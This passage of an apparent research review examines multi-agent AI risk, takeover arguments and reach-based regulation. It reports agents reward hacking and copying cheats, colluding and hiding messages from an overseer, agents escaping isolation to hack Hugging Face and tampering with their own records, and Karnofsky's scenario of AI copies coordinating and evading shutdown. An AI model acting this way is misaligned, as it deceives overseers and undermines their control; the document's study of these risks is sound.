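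Above the threshold, the expected damage can grow with the square of the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a one in a million chance of starting an outbreak on a given day, and an outbreak reaches 30% of all agents. With 1,000 agents, there is a 0.1% chance each day of an outbreak that affects 300 agents, so the average is 0.3 affected agents a day. With 10,000 agents, both the chance and the size are ten times as large, so the average is 30. If failures didn't spread, the average would rise only from 0.001 to 0.01. The growth slows once there are so many agents that an outbreak is almost certain.

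Measuring R is harder than this arithmetic suggests. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats it as a property of each deployment, because repeated contacts, shared causes and rules that block certain actions all shift the threshold. Agents can also recover. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found that an agent's chance of adopting a claim follows an S-shaped curve as more of its peers endorse it. A test with one endorsement could therefore miss a claim that spreads easily once several agents repeat it. The paper also found that a consensus was much harder to remove than to establish, so reducing contacts to their old level may not undo an outbreak.

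### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into three classes, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. Each trained model was following its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

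Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. A test called GovSim had 15 language models share resources such as the fish in a lake. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more.

Agents can cooperate in ways people don't want, such as colluding to keep prices high, even if nobody intends it. Many German petrol stations began using software to set their prices in 2017. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

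Better models should reduce miscoordination, since they can communicate and predict one another's behaviour more accurately. Hammond and colleagues don't expect them to reduce conflict or collusion, because a more capable agent may also be better at pursuing its own side's interests. Collusion is a particular problem for safety when one model checks another's work. In one experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

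These examples come from older models or much simpler software, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But the examples show that agents can fail as a group even when each one does what its designer asked.

### Cheating among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that bad behaviour spreads. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

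Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

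Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this higher rate mostly to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

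The effect varied by model. In a later experiment, all the agents read the sentence about acceptance, and Vaid changed only the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Two small open models, which Vaid tested separately, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only one of the six commercial models not from OpenAI, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

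Agents seem to have copied accepted cheats partly because they took acceptance as permission. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents how to pass the test, which may be why rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

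Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. With the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that the system had accepted it.

The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting new sessions often might therefore limit the spread, but useful context would be lost.

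To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted". Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those with none. On one of the two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, growing by about 40% a round. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

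Not all of that growth came from copying. In a network with 191 unplanted agents, 11% is about 21 cheaters, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters must have got the idea some other way. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' other programming problem, so all the spread came from just one problem.

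The experiments on labels are strong evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid gave otherwise identical agents different records. The contrast between 44% and 2% is weaker evidence, because Vaid didn't randomly assign which neighbours cheated, except for the planted agent. The often-quoted total of 20,111 agents counts the same agent again in each round. Removing the repeats in the two largest multi-round experiments leaves about 12,400 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

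These experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in real companies. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a test that agents couldn't pass honestly. Real tasks can usually be solved honestly, and a real team might delete bad code instead of leaving it where every agent can read it. But impossible tasks sometimes occur by accident, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

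That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents came to act together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

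OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. More than 50 joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, and by 13 July the agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that the test's designers did not know were impossible. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, partly because they expected it to help the group.

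The board made the group more capable than any member alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but gave the others information. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR concluded that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

The misbehaviour probably spread from agent to agent and also arose separately among similar agents with similar tasks. Agents were usually already trying to cheat when they discovered the board, which points to a common cause. The attack is harder to explain by a common cause. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and hundreds dropped other projects after one agent reported progress. With 1,200 agents reading the same board,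 nearly all of the 719,400 possible pairs could exchange information.

METR's account has gaps, partly because OpenAI set the scope, which excluded later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems and the question of how training had produced this behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR says no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and some agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. OpenAI had told these agents to hack something, so the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would behave this way. But it does show that agents can start cooperating at scale without anyone instructing them to.

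### What happened on Moltbook

Open networks, where agents with different owners interact, might seem the best place to look for failures that spread between agents. The best known is Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete.

The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned them, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher named Nagli said he had told his own agent to register 1 million accounts.

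*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how many accounts ran on their own. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent following its schedule, and irregular ones suggest a person prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% (about 1,500) looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Li couldn't classify the many accounts that posted less often.

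A 44-hour shutdown of the site provided a partial check on this method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if people were operating them. The method can still misclassify a person who schedules posts or an agent that runs at odd hours.

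Li traced none of the six viral stories to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, and almost 94% of comments were direct replies to a post instead of continuations of a conversation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly found that agents on Moltbook adapted little to one another and that no agent kept a lasting influence.

Ideas can spread between agents if someone designs them to. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They tested the messages on chains of agents that met in pairs and kept only their saved files between meetings. Agents that had saved the message in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so the message would spread if each agent met at least two others. Agents that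 had saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of meetings, so each would have to meet at least six others for it to spread.

The same search failed on a private copy of Moltbook, where unrelated posts diluted the message and agents were more suspicious. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread such messages on the real site, but no sign that any had spread far. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, and warned agents sometimes talked others out of the idea. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

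Moltbook is reassuring about persuasion between strangers, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that share a job. Its agents had no common task and little reason to use one another's output, whereas Vaid's agents and those in the July incident had a common task and good reason to use one another's work. A cheat that makes code pass is also more useful to an agent than a stranger's manifesto. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not help against such a cheat, because the cheat looks like ordinary work.

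### Whether markets and protocols can make groups safer

Interaction can also prevent failures, as when one agent catches another's mistake. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect these benefits. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that a group of agents could be easier to govern than one very capable system.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents trading with one another could act too fast for people to intervene, as automated trading programs are thought to have done in the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. The paper proposes "sandbox economies", which are agent markets with controlled connections to the human economy, so that a crisis inside one is less likely to spread beyond it.

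A later paper by an overlapping team, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), argues that such a market may be "a more governable substrate". People can't easily inspect a model's internal reasoning, but they can record and regulate what agents send to one another. The proposals include:

- automatic pauses when activity between agents rises unusually fast
- deposits that an agent loses if it causes harm
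- reputations that determine which agents can take part
- charges for actions that impose costs on others
- identities that link every agent to a legal owner

The spreading model gives this argument some support, because an imperfect safeguard can stop an outbreak if it blocks more than 1 − 1/R of transmissions. That is just over a third if R is 1.5, and just over two-thirds if R is 3. Pauses reduce how many others each agent reaches, while deposits and reputations could make agents less likely to adopt bad behaviour. The warnings in Vaid's networks worked imperfectly, but they kept cheating well below the level it reached without them.

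Markets also need a way to tell good work from bad, and mistakes in that judgment can spread. In Vaid's results, an automated check accepted cheats, and its approval encouraged other agents to copy them. Paying for accepted work or basing reputations on it could make this worse. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see. For complex work, the DeepMind researchers suggest AI judges, but these may share the agents' blind spots, just as Kohli's nine judges were worth only about two independent ones.

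The researchers themselves raise other problems. Careful agents may cost more to run and lose business to careless ones. A market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection can also let failures out. Requiring people to approve important actions doesn't work if agents propose them faster than anyone can read them. The July incident shows how difficult isolation is, since OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and reach the internet even though the company controlled the whole test.

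Nobody has yet tested these markets at scale. Their limits would be easiest to enforce inside one company, which can decide what all its agents read and where they send their work. On the open internet, thousands of owners would have to accept the same limits, and each could gain by letting its own agents ignore them.

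## Whether large numbers make AI harder to withdraw or control

When a model turns out to have a serious flaw, its developer can usually stop running it. Wide use could make this last resort less dependable, because people who rely on the model will resist losing it and the company that runs it may lose customers. Some researchers also worry that AI systems with harmful aims could become too numerous for people to shut down.

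### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the problem of withdrawal in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the early twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When crashes and traffic jams became bigger problems, much of the country already depended on driving.

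A large number of users makes withdrawing a flawed AI system harder to justify mainly when it raises the cost of switching per person. If the flaw does $2 of harm to the average user, and switching to another system costs that user $1, withdrawing the flawed system is worthwhile whether it has a thousand users or a billion. But if people build more of their work around the system until switching costs them $3 each, they will be better off living with the flaw. Large numbers can raise the cost per person if, for example, no rival has enough chips to take on a billion new customers at once.

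Since nobody can foresee every harm, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives available.

### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI's attempt to remove GPT-4o, the model whose April 2025 update made it flatter users, is a rare test of the dilemma in AI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. Most users lost access to the old model the same day. Thousands protested within hours, and OpenAI gave way within days.

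| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, and most users lose GPT-4o |
| Within days | GPT-4o returns as an option for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT may move sensitive conversations to another model, whichever one the user chose |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-4o's retirement |
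| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT for ordinary users |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it too |

The last date comes from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI gave these customers seven more weeks to use GPT-4o in the custom chatbots they had built.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it for work. Lai also found that many people objected to having no choice, as well as to the new model. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In a comment included in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), someone writing in Japanese described spending a morning crying and asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

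The protest was small compared with ChatGPT's audience, then about 700 million people a week. The posts in Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts. Many more people may have agreed without using the hashtag, but the episode suggests that a devoted minority can delay a withdrawal even if most users hardly notice it.

OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring GPT-4o because it had made newer models warmer and easier to customise, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. With about 900 million weekly users, that would be at most 900,000 people. But most users could not choose the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that it had come back only for paying subscribers. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers that February, so up to nearly 2% of the people who could choose GPT-4o may still have been choosing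 it.

Collingridge's account fits the first half of this story well, since OpenAI acknowledged that it learned more about how people used GPT-4o day to day only after it had taken the model away and brought it back. The account fits the second half less well, because the protests delayed the retirement by 190 days but didn't prevent it. OpenAI used the time to build replacements that more people would accept, and it gave two weeks' notice before the retirement. People kept protesting, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from the eight months to March 2026, but the model didn't return to ChatGPT.

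It was also an easy case in some ways, because users could move to another model in the same app on the day they lost the old one. A company whose software depends on one model's exact behaviour has to test a replacement before switching, which is probably one reason business customers got more time. Withdrawing every capable model at once would be harder still, because users would have no capable model to move to.

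The case is less reassuring about safety. After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over it, but kept offering the older model to paying subscribers until February 2026. OpenAI might have acted sooner if the flaw had been more dangerous, so the episode shows only that customers' wishes can outweigh a moderate concern. The flaw may even have strengthened users' resistance to losing the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. This can happen without the model planning it, because a developer that trains a model on what users like may produce one that users would hate to lose.

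### Why nobody can recall open weights

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o because the weights were on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. The weights are a computer file, and every download is a complete copy that works without contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original or revoke the licence, but the copies stay on other people's machines, and it usually has no list of who has them. People can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards, and those who do have no reason to install a corrected version that restores them.

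In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

Hardware still limits what people can do with a model's weights. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold, so most people who want to run it have to rent chips. A government could order cloud companies to stop hosting such a model, which would greatly reduce the number of running instances. The order wouldn't stop people from running models small enough for a laptop. Orders like this would be more effective if the best results came to require a lot of computation for every answer, because the weights would then be less useful to anyone without many chips.

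Open weights also protect users from losing a model they like, as GPT-4o's admirers did. If OpenAI had published the weights, people could have kept using the model for as long as they could pay to run it, whether or not it was good for them.

### Gradual disempowerment

A broader version of the dilemma doesn't involve any particular model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

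"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions need human work. A government that relies on taxes from wages has to keep its workforce healthy and educated, and a company whose staff can strike has to give some weight to what they want.

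AI could remove this need. Once it does a job better or more cheaply than people do, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Workers then lose both their wages and the power to strike. AI systems may also pursue whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people, more effectively than human staff did. Each change makes the next harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing voters and governments. In the last step, the changes become permanent because people no longer have enough resources to reverse them.

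The economic part of the argument relies on the fact that wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Most people can spend because they work, so an economy that stopped needing their work might also stop producing what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In a relative case, the economy might triple in size while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Workers would earn 50% more in total, so many might welcome the change, even though their share of economic power had halved. In an absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

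Withdrawing AI would become harder at every stage. Firms and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer people could do the work if AI were later withdrawn. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies for most of its revenue would have to give up that revenue to restrict them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. There is good reason to doubt this, because AI companies need paying customers and permission to build data centres and power stations. Mass unemployment would threaten both while people could still vote. Such a crisis might slow AI progress long before people permanently lost control.

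Another reply is that people could use AI to defend their own interests. An assistant loyal to its user could explain a proposed law, find others affected by it and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that making individual systems loyal is not enough, because competition would still favour firms and governments that left people out. Much depends on whether loyal assistants would help people agree to limit that competition, which nobody has tested at scale.

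Oil-rich countries offer some evidence about states that don't depend on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, which supports the argument. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. Norway still needs its people to work, though, so it isn't a full test of a state that could do without them.

The early steps of the argument are more convincing than the last one. Firms clearly have reasons to replace people with cheaper machines, but a permanent loss of control requires every major country to allow this and none to reverse it while it still can.

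### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, was concerned with a much more abrupt loss of control. In 2022 he argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because there would be so many of them. The argument has six steps:

1. A company builds an AI system that can do roughly any job a person could do from a computer.
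2. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company can run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money, buy or rent more chips and find ways to use them more efficiently, so their number grows into the billions.
4. They share the aim of taking power from people, and they coordinate.
5. They acquire servers and property that people can't shut down.
6. With human-level skills and comparable numbers and resources, they can overpower humanity.

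Karnofsky doesn't argue here that AI systems would want to do this. He assumes it and asks what would happen next.

His estimate of the number of copies uses figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations, about 33,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

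The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces.

The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which would be 10¹⁵ calculations a second. It also depends on how long training took, because a shorter training run needs more chips, and the company could run more copies at once on those chips:

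| Calculations per second for each copy | Copies at once, if training took a year | Copies at once, if training took 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 320 million | 1.2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 million | 120 million |

Running one copy on today's chips may take even more than 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By the end of 2027, the world will have the equivalent of about 83 million H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By Karnofsky's method, at 10¹⁴ calculations a second per copy, they could run 830 million copies. Li and Bye estimated only 30 to 170 million for frontier models, mainly because long contexts run into memory limits. Karnofsky's method overstates the number of copies these chips can run by a factor of 5 to 28. Even so, one company could run far more copies than it has employees.

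### How quickly AI research effort could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, estimates that the amount of AI research effort the world's chips could supply is growing about 25-fold a year. More efficient models account for a factor of 10 and additional chips for a factor of 2.5. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI did 1% as much research as people do, 25-fold annual growth would let it catch up in less than a year and a half.

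They were concerned with the speed of technological progress, not with whether AI could win a war. But faster research also matters to Karnofsky's argument, because in his scenario the copies multiply partly by finding ways to run more of themselves on each chip.

A 25-fold increase in effort doesn't mean 25 times as much progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two teams doing the same research produce little more than one. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers are available. Hiring every engineer in the world wouldn't enable a factory to build robots twice as efficiently ten minutes later.

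Trammell thinks AI researchers will be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with all the knowledge of existing ones, so they don't need years of education. But copies also share biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He still expects automated research to speed up technological progress greatly. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly researchers find better ways to divide up the work, which almost nobody has measured.

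There is one early measurement for groups of agents. The philosopher Toby Ord found that a group of four needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance, so it could finish in half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's conclusion that using ten times as many agents is worth only three to five times as many tokens for one agent. This loss compounds:

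| Increase in agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 to 5 times |
| 1,000 times | 27 to 125 times |
| 1 million times | about 700 to 16,000 times |

If all the 25-fold yearly growth came from adding agents to the same problem, it would be equivalent to multiplying effort by roughly 5 to 10 each year, which is still far faster than human research grows. Ord had hoped to find a larger loss from adding agents, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but he didn't. The figures in the lower rows are much less certain because they extend the pattern far beyond a group of four.

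Naam is more sceptical and thinks the benefit of extra agents on harder problems may stop growing altogether. He reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This shows that a large increase in activity can mean little by itself, although the tokens may also have gone towards better experiments or other work.

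There is evidence on the other side. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, with a swarm of about 10,000 agents. This doesn't refute Naam, since a smaller group might have solved it with more time, but it shows that swarms can work on very hard problems. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) go further and suggest that human-level AI could first appear as a society of agents more capable than any one model. Naam says he would like more experimental data.

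Karnofsky assumes that each AI copy is already as capable as a skilled person, so his argument doesn't depend on swarms being brilliant. Diminishing returns to research would slow growth in the number of copies, but would matter less for hacking a thousand companies at once, because each hack can proceed separately. Naam's objection is therefore stronger against a sudden leap in intelligence than against a large force of competent agents.

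### Whether the copies would act together

The least certain step is that the copies would share an aim and coordinate. Copies of one model tend to share harmful habits, but that doesn't mean they share a goal. If each copy's only goal were to finish its own task, a million copies could have a million different goals and compete for the same chips.

Even agents with the same goal can cooperate badly. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which groups of four agents had to make a decision. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, and only one or some of the agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the facts almost always succeeded. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 were the exception, at about 85%, so poor coordination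 may be a temporary weakness.

Hundreds of agents worked together against Hugging Face in July 2026, but they came from one company and their tasks gave them an immediate reason to cooperate. A worldwide takeover would probably require models from rival companies to cooperate secretly for much longer, which is far harder. Still, the July incident makes it less safe to assume that large groups of agents will stay disorganised.

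If AI systems don't share aims, larger numbers could make people safer. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that the greatest danger is concentrated power and that AI in many hands is safer than a few models under tight control. Karnofsky considered a similar objection about a balance of power and answered that it fails if the AI systems on all sides are willing to coordinate against people. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI systems would be willing to do this. Naam's case is stronger if different companies' models have different aims, but having many models gives no protection against a flaw they all share.

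People also find it hard to supervise so many agents. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at a time and wants large swarms outlawed. If one person could watch ten, 30 million agents running around the clock would need 3 million supervisors at any moment, or 12.6 million employees working 40-hour weeks. For 1.9 billion agents, it would take about 800 million employees. Davenport's limit is a guess, and people can use software to check agents' work, but they can't directly supervise as many agents as the larger forecasts predict.

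### Whether people could switch off the hardware

Karnofsky expects a large population of hostile AI systems to find ways to avoid being turned off, though he accepts that people's control of the buildings, electricity and chips would make this harder. The systems could persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or break into a company's own servers and make it look as though they were still doing their assigned work.

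A large hidden population of agents would need a lot of power. In the benchmark described earlier, one megawatt ran 61,400 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a million would need about 16 megawatts, as much as a small data centre uses. A million agents on Claude Fable 5 would need 500 to 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station, and that would be very difficult to hide in one place. Agents that used a model that needs less power and were spread over thousands of rented servers would be much harder to find, especially among customers doing ordinary work.

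Identifying misaligned agents might be harder than cutting their power. In Karnofsky's scenario, they behave well until they have a good chance of winning, so people would not know which ones to stop. If the misalignment came from the model's weights, the only safe choice might be to stop every copy. That would be easy for a chatbot with a thousand users, but much harder for a model that processed payments and managed hospital records. Wide use would then help misaligned AI even if the systems never coordinated, because people would hesitate to shut down a model they relied on.

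Switching a system off is therefore a protection, but it works best before people rely on the system and while they know where its copies are running. Karnofsky's six steps could happen, but each is less certain than it may seem given the large numbers. The number of copies is a poor guide to the danger without evidence about their aims, abilities and access to hardware.

### The case for looking inside AI companies

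The most dangerous systems may have no public users. In Karnofsky's scenario, the company that builds the first human-level system starts by running hundreds of millions of copies for its own research and profit. He expects wide public use to follow, but doesn't think the danger depends on it. Even if society ran only a few such systems, one could break into enough servers to copy itself and earn money to rent more servers.

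Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, developed this objection in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025). A company can use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The most valuable internal use is AI research, which may require access to training code, computing power and future models. A misaligned model with that access could pass its aims on to its successors or divert chips to its own purposes. Since each model would help build the next, the problem could grow before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

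The report also describes a danger that doesn't require misaligned AI. If automated research put one company far ahead, a few people there could gain enormous power without the public or the government noticing. Stix and colleagues want companies to apply their safety rules to internal use, control which people and systems have access, and share some information with governments.

Events since then have strengthened the objection. OpenAI's internal use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test, so a count of ChatGPT's users would not have included them. Some of OpenAI's agents later broke into the company's own systems. But Naam reports a large increase in tokens and only a small increase in experiments, which suggests that internal agents had not yet sped up research nearly as much as they had increased activity.

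Customers' payments also help to buy the chips that a company's internal agents run on. Public use exposes flaws too, because a billion people will try things that a few thousand employees never would. A model used only inside the company gets much less of this scrutiny.

Public user numbers are still the right measure of how many people a flawed chatbot can harm or how many would miss it. Assessing the risk that Stix and colleagues describe would require knowing how many agents a company runs internally, how capable they are and what they can change. Outsiders rarely get that information. A company that relies on an internal model for research might fall behind its rivals by switching it off, even though such a model should be the easiest kind to withdraw because it has no public users to protest.

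## Laws that apply according to the number of users

Some laws have a reach threshold, meaning that they apply only once enough people use a service or model. The best-known is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has been one of these services since 31 August 2026. Other laws have a compute threshold, which is based on how much computation a developer used to train a model, so they can apply before anyone uses it.

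### The case for counting users

A flawed system tends to do more harm when more people are exposed to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that slightly slants its answers about a political question may barely influence any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. Such harms come from ordinary use and don't require an especially capable model, so Röttger and colleagues think they are almost certainly happening already.

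They also think reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe. That is probably true of bias, but it understates the risk from a flaw that makes every copy of a popular model fail on the same day.

Large companies can also bear the cost of regulation more easily. A €5 million audit would cost 10 cents per user for a service with 50 million users and €50 per user for one with 100,000. Applying the same duty to both could drive small companies out and leave the market to the largest ones.

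Finally, individual users can't protect themselves from risks they share. A user can notice that a recipe is wrong, but can't see that a million other people got the same slanted answer. Even a user who knew about the slant would have little reason to switch systems, because one person leaving wouldn't change the slant's effect on an election.

### How the Digital Services Act counts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines. Its threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The article reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* requires the Commission to adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5% or more.

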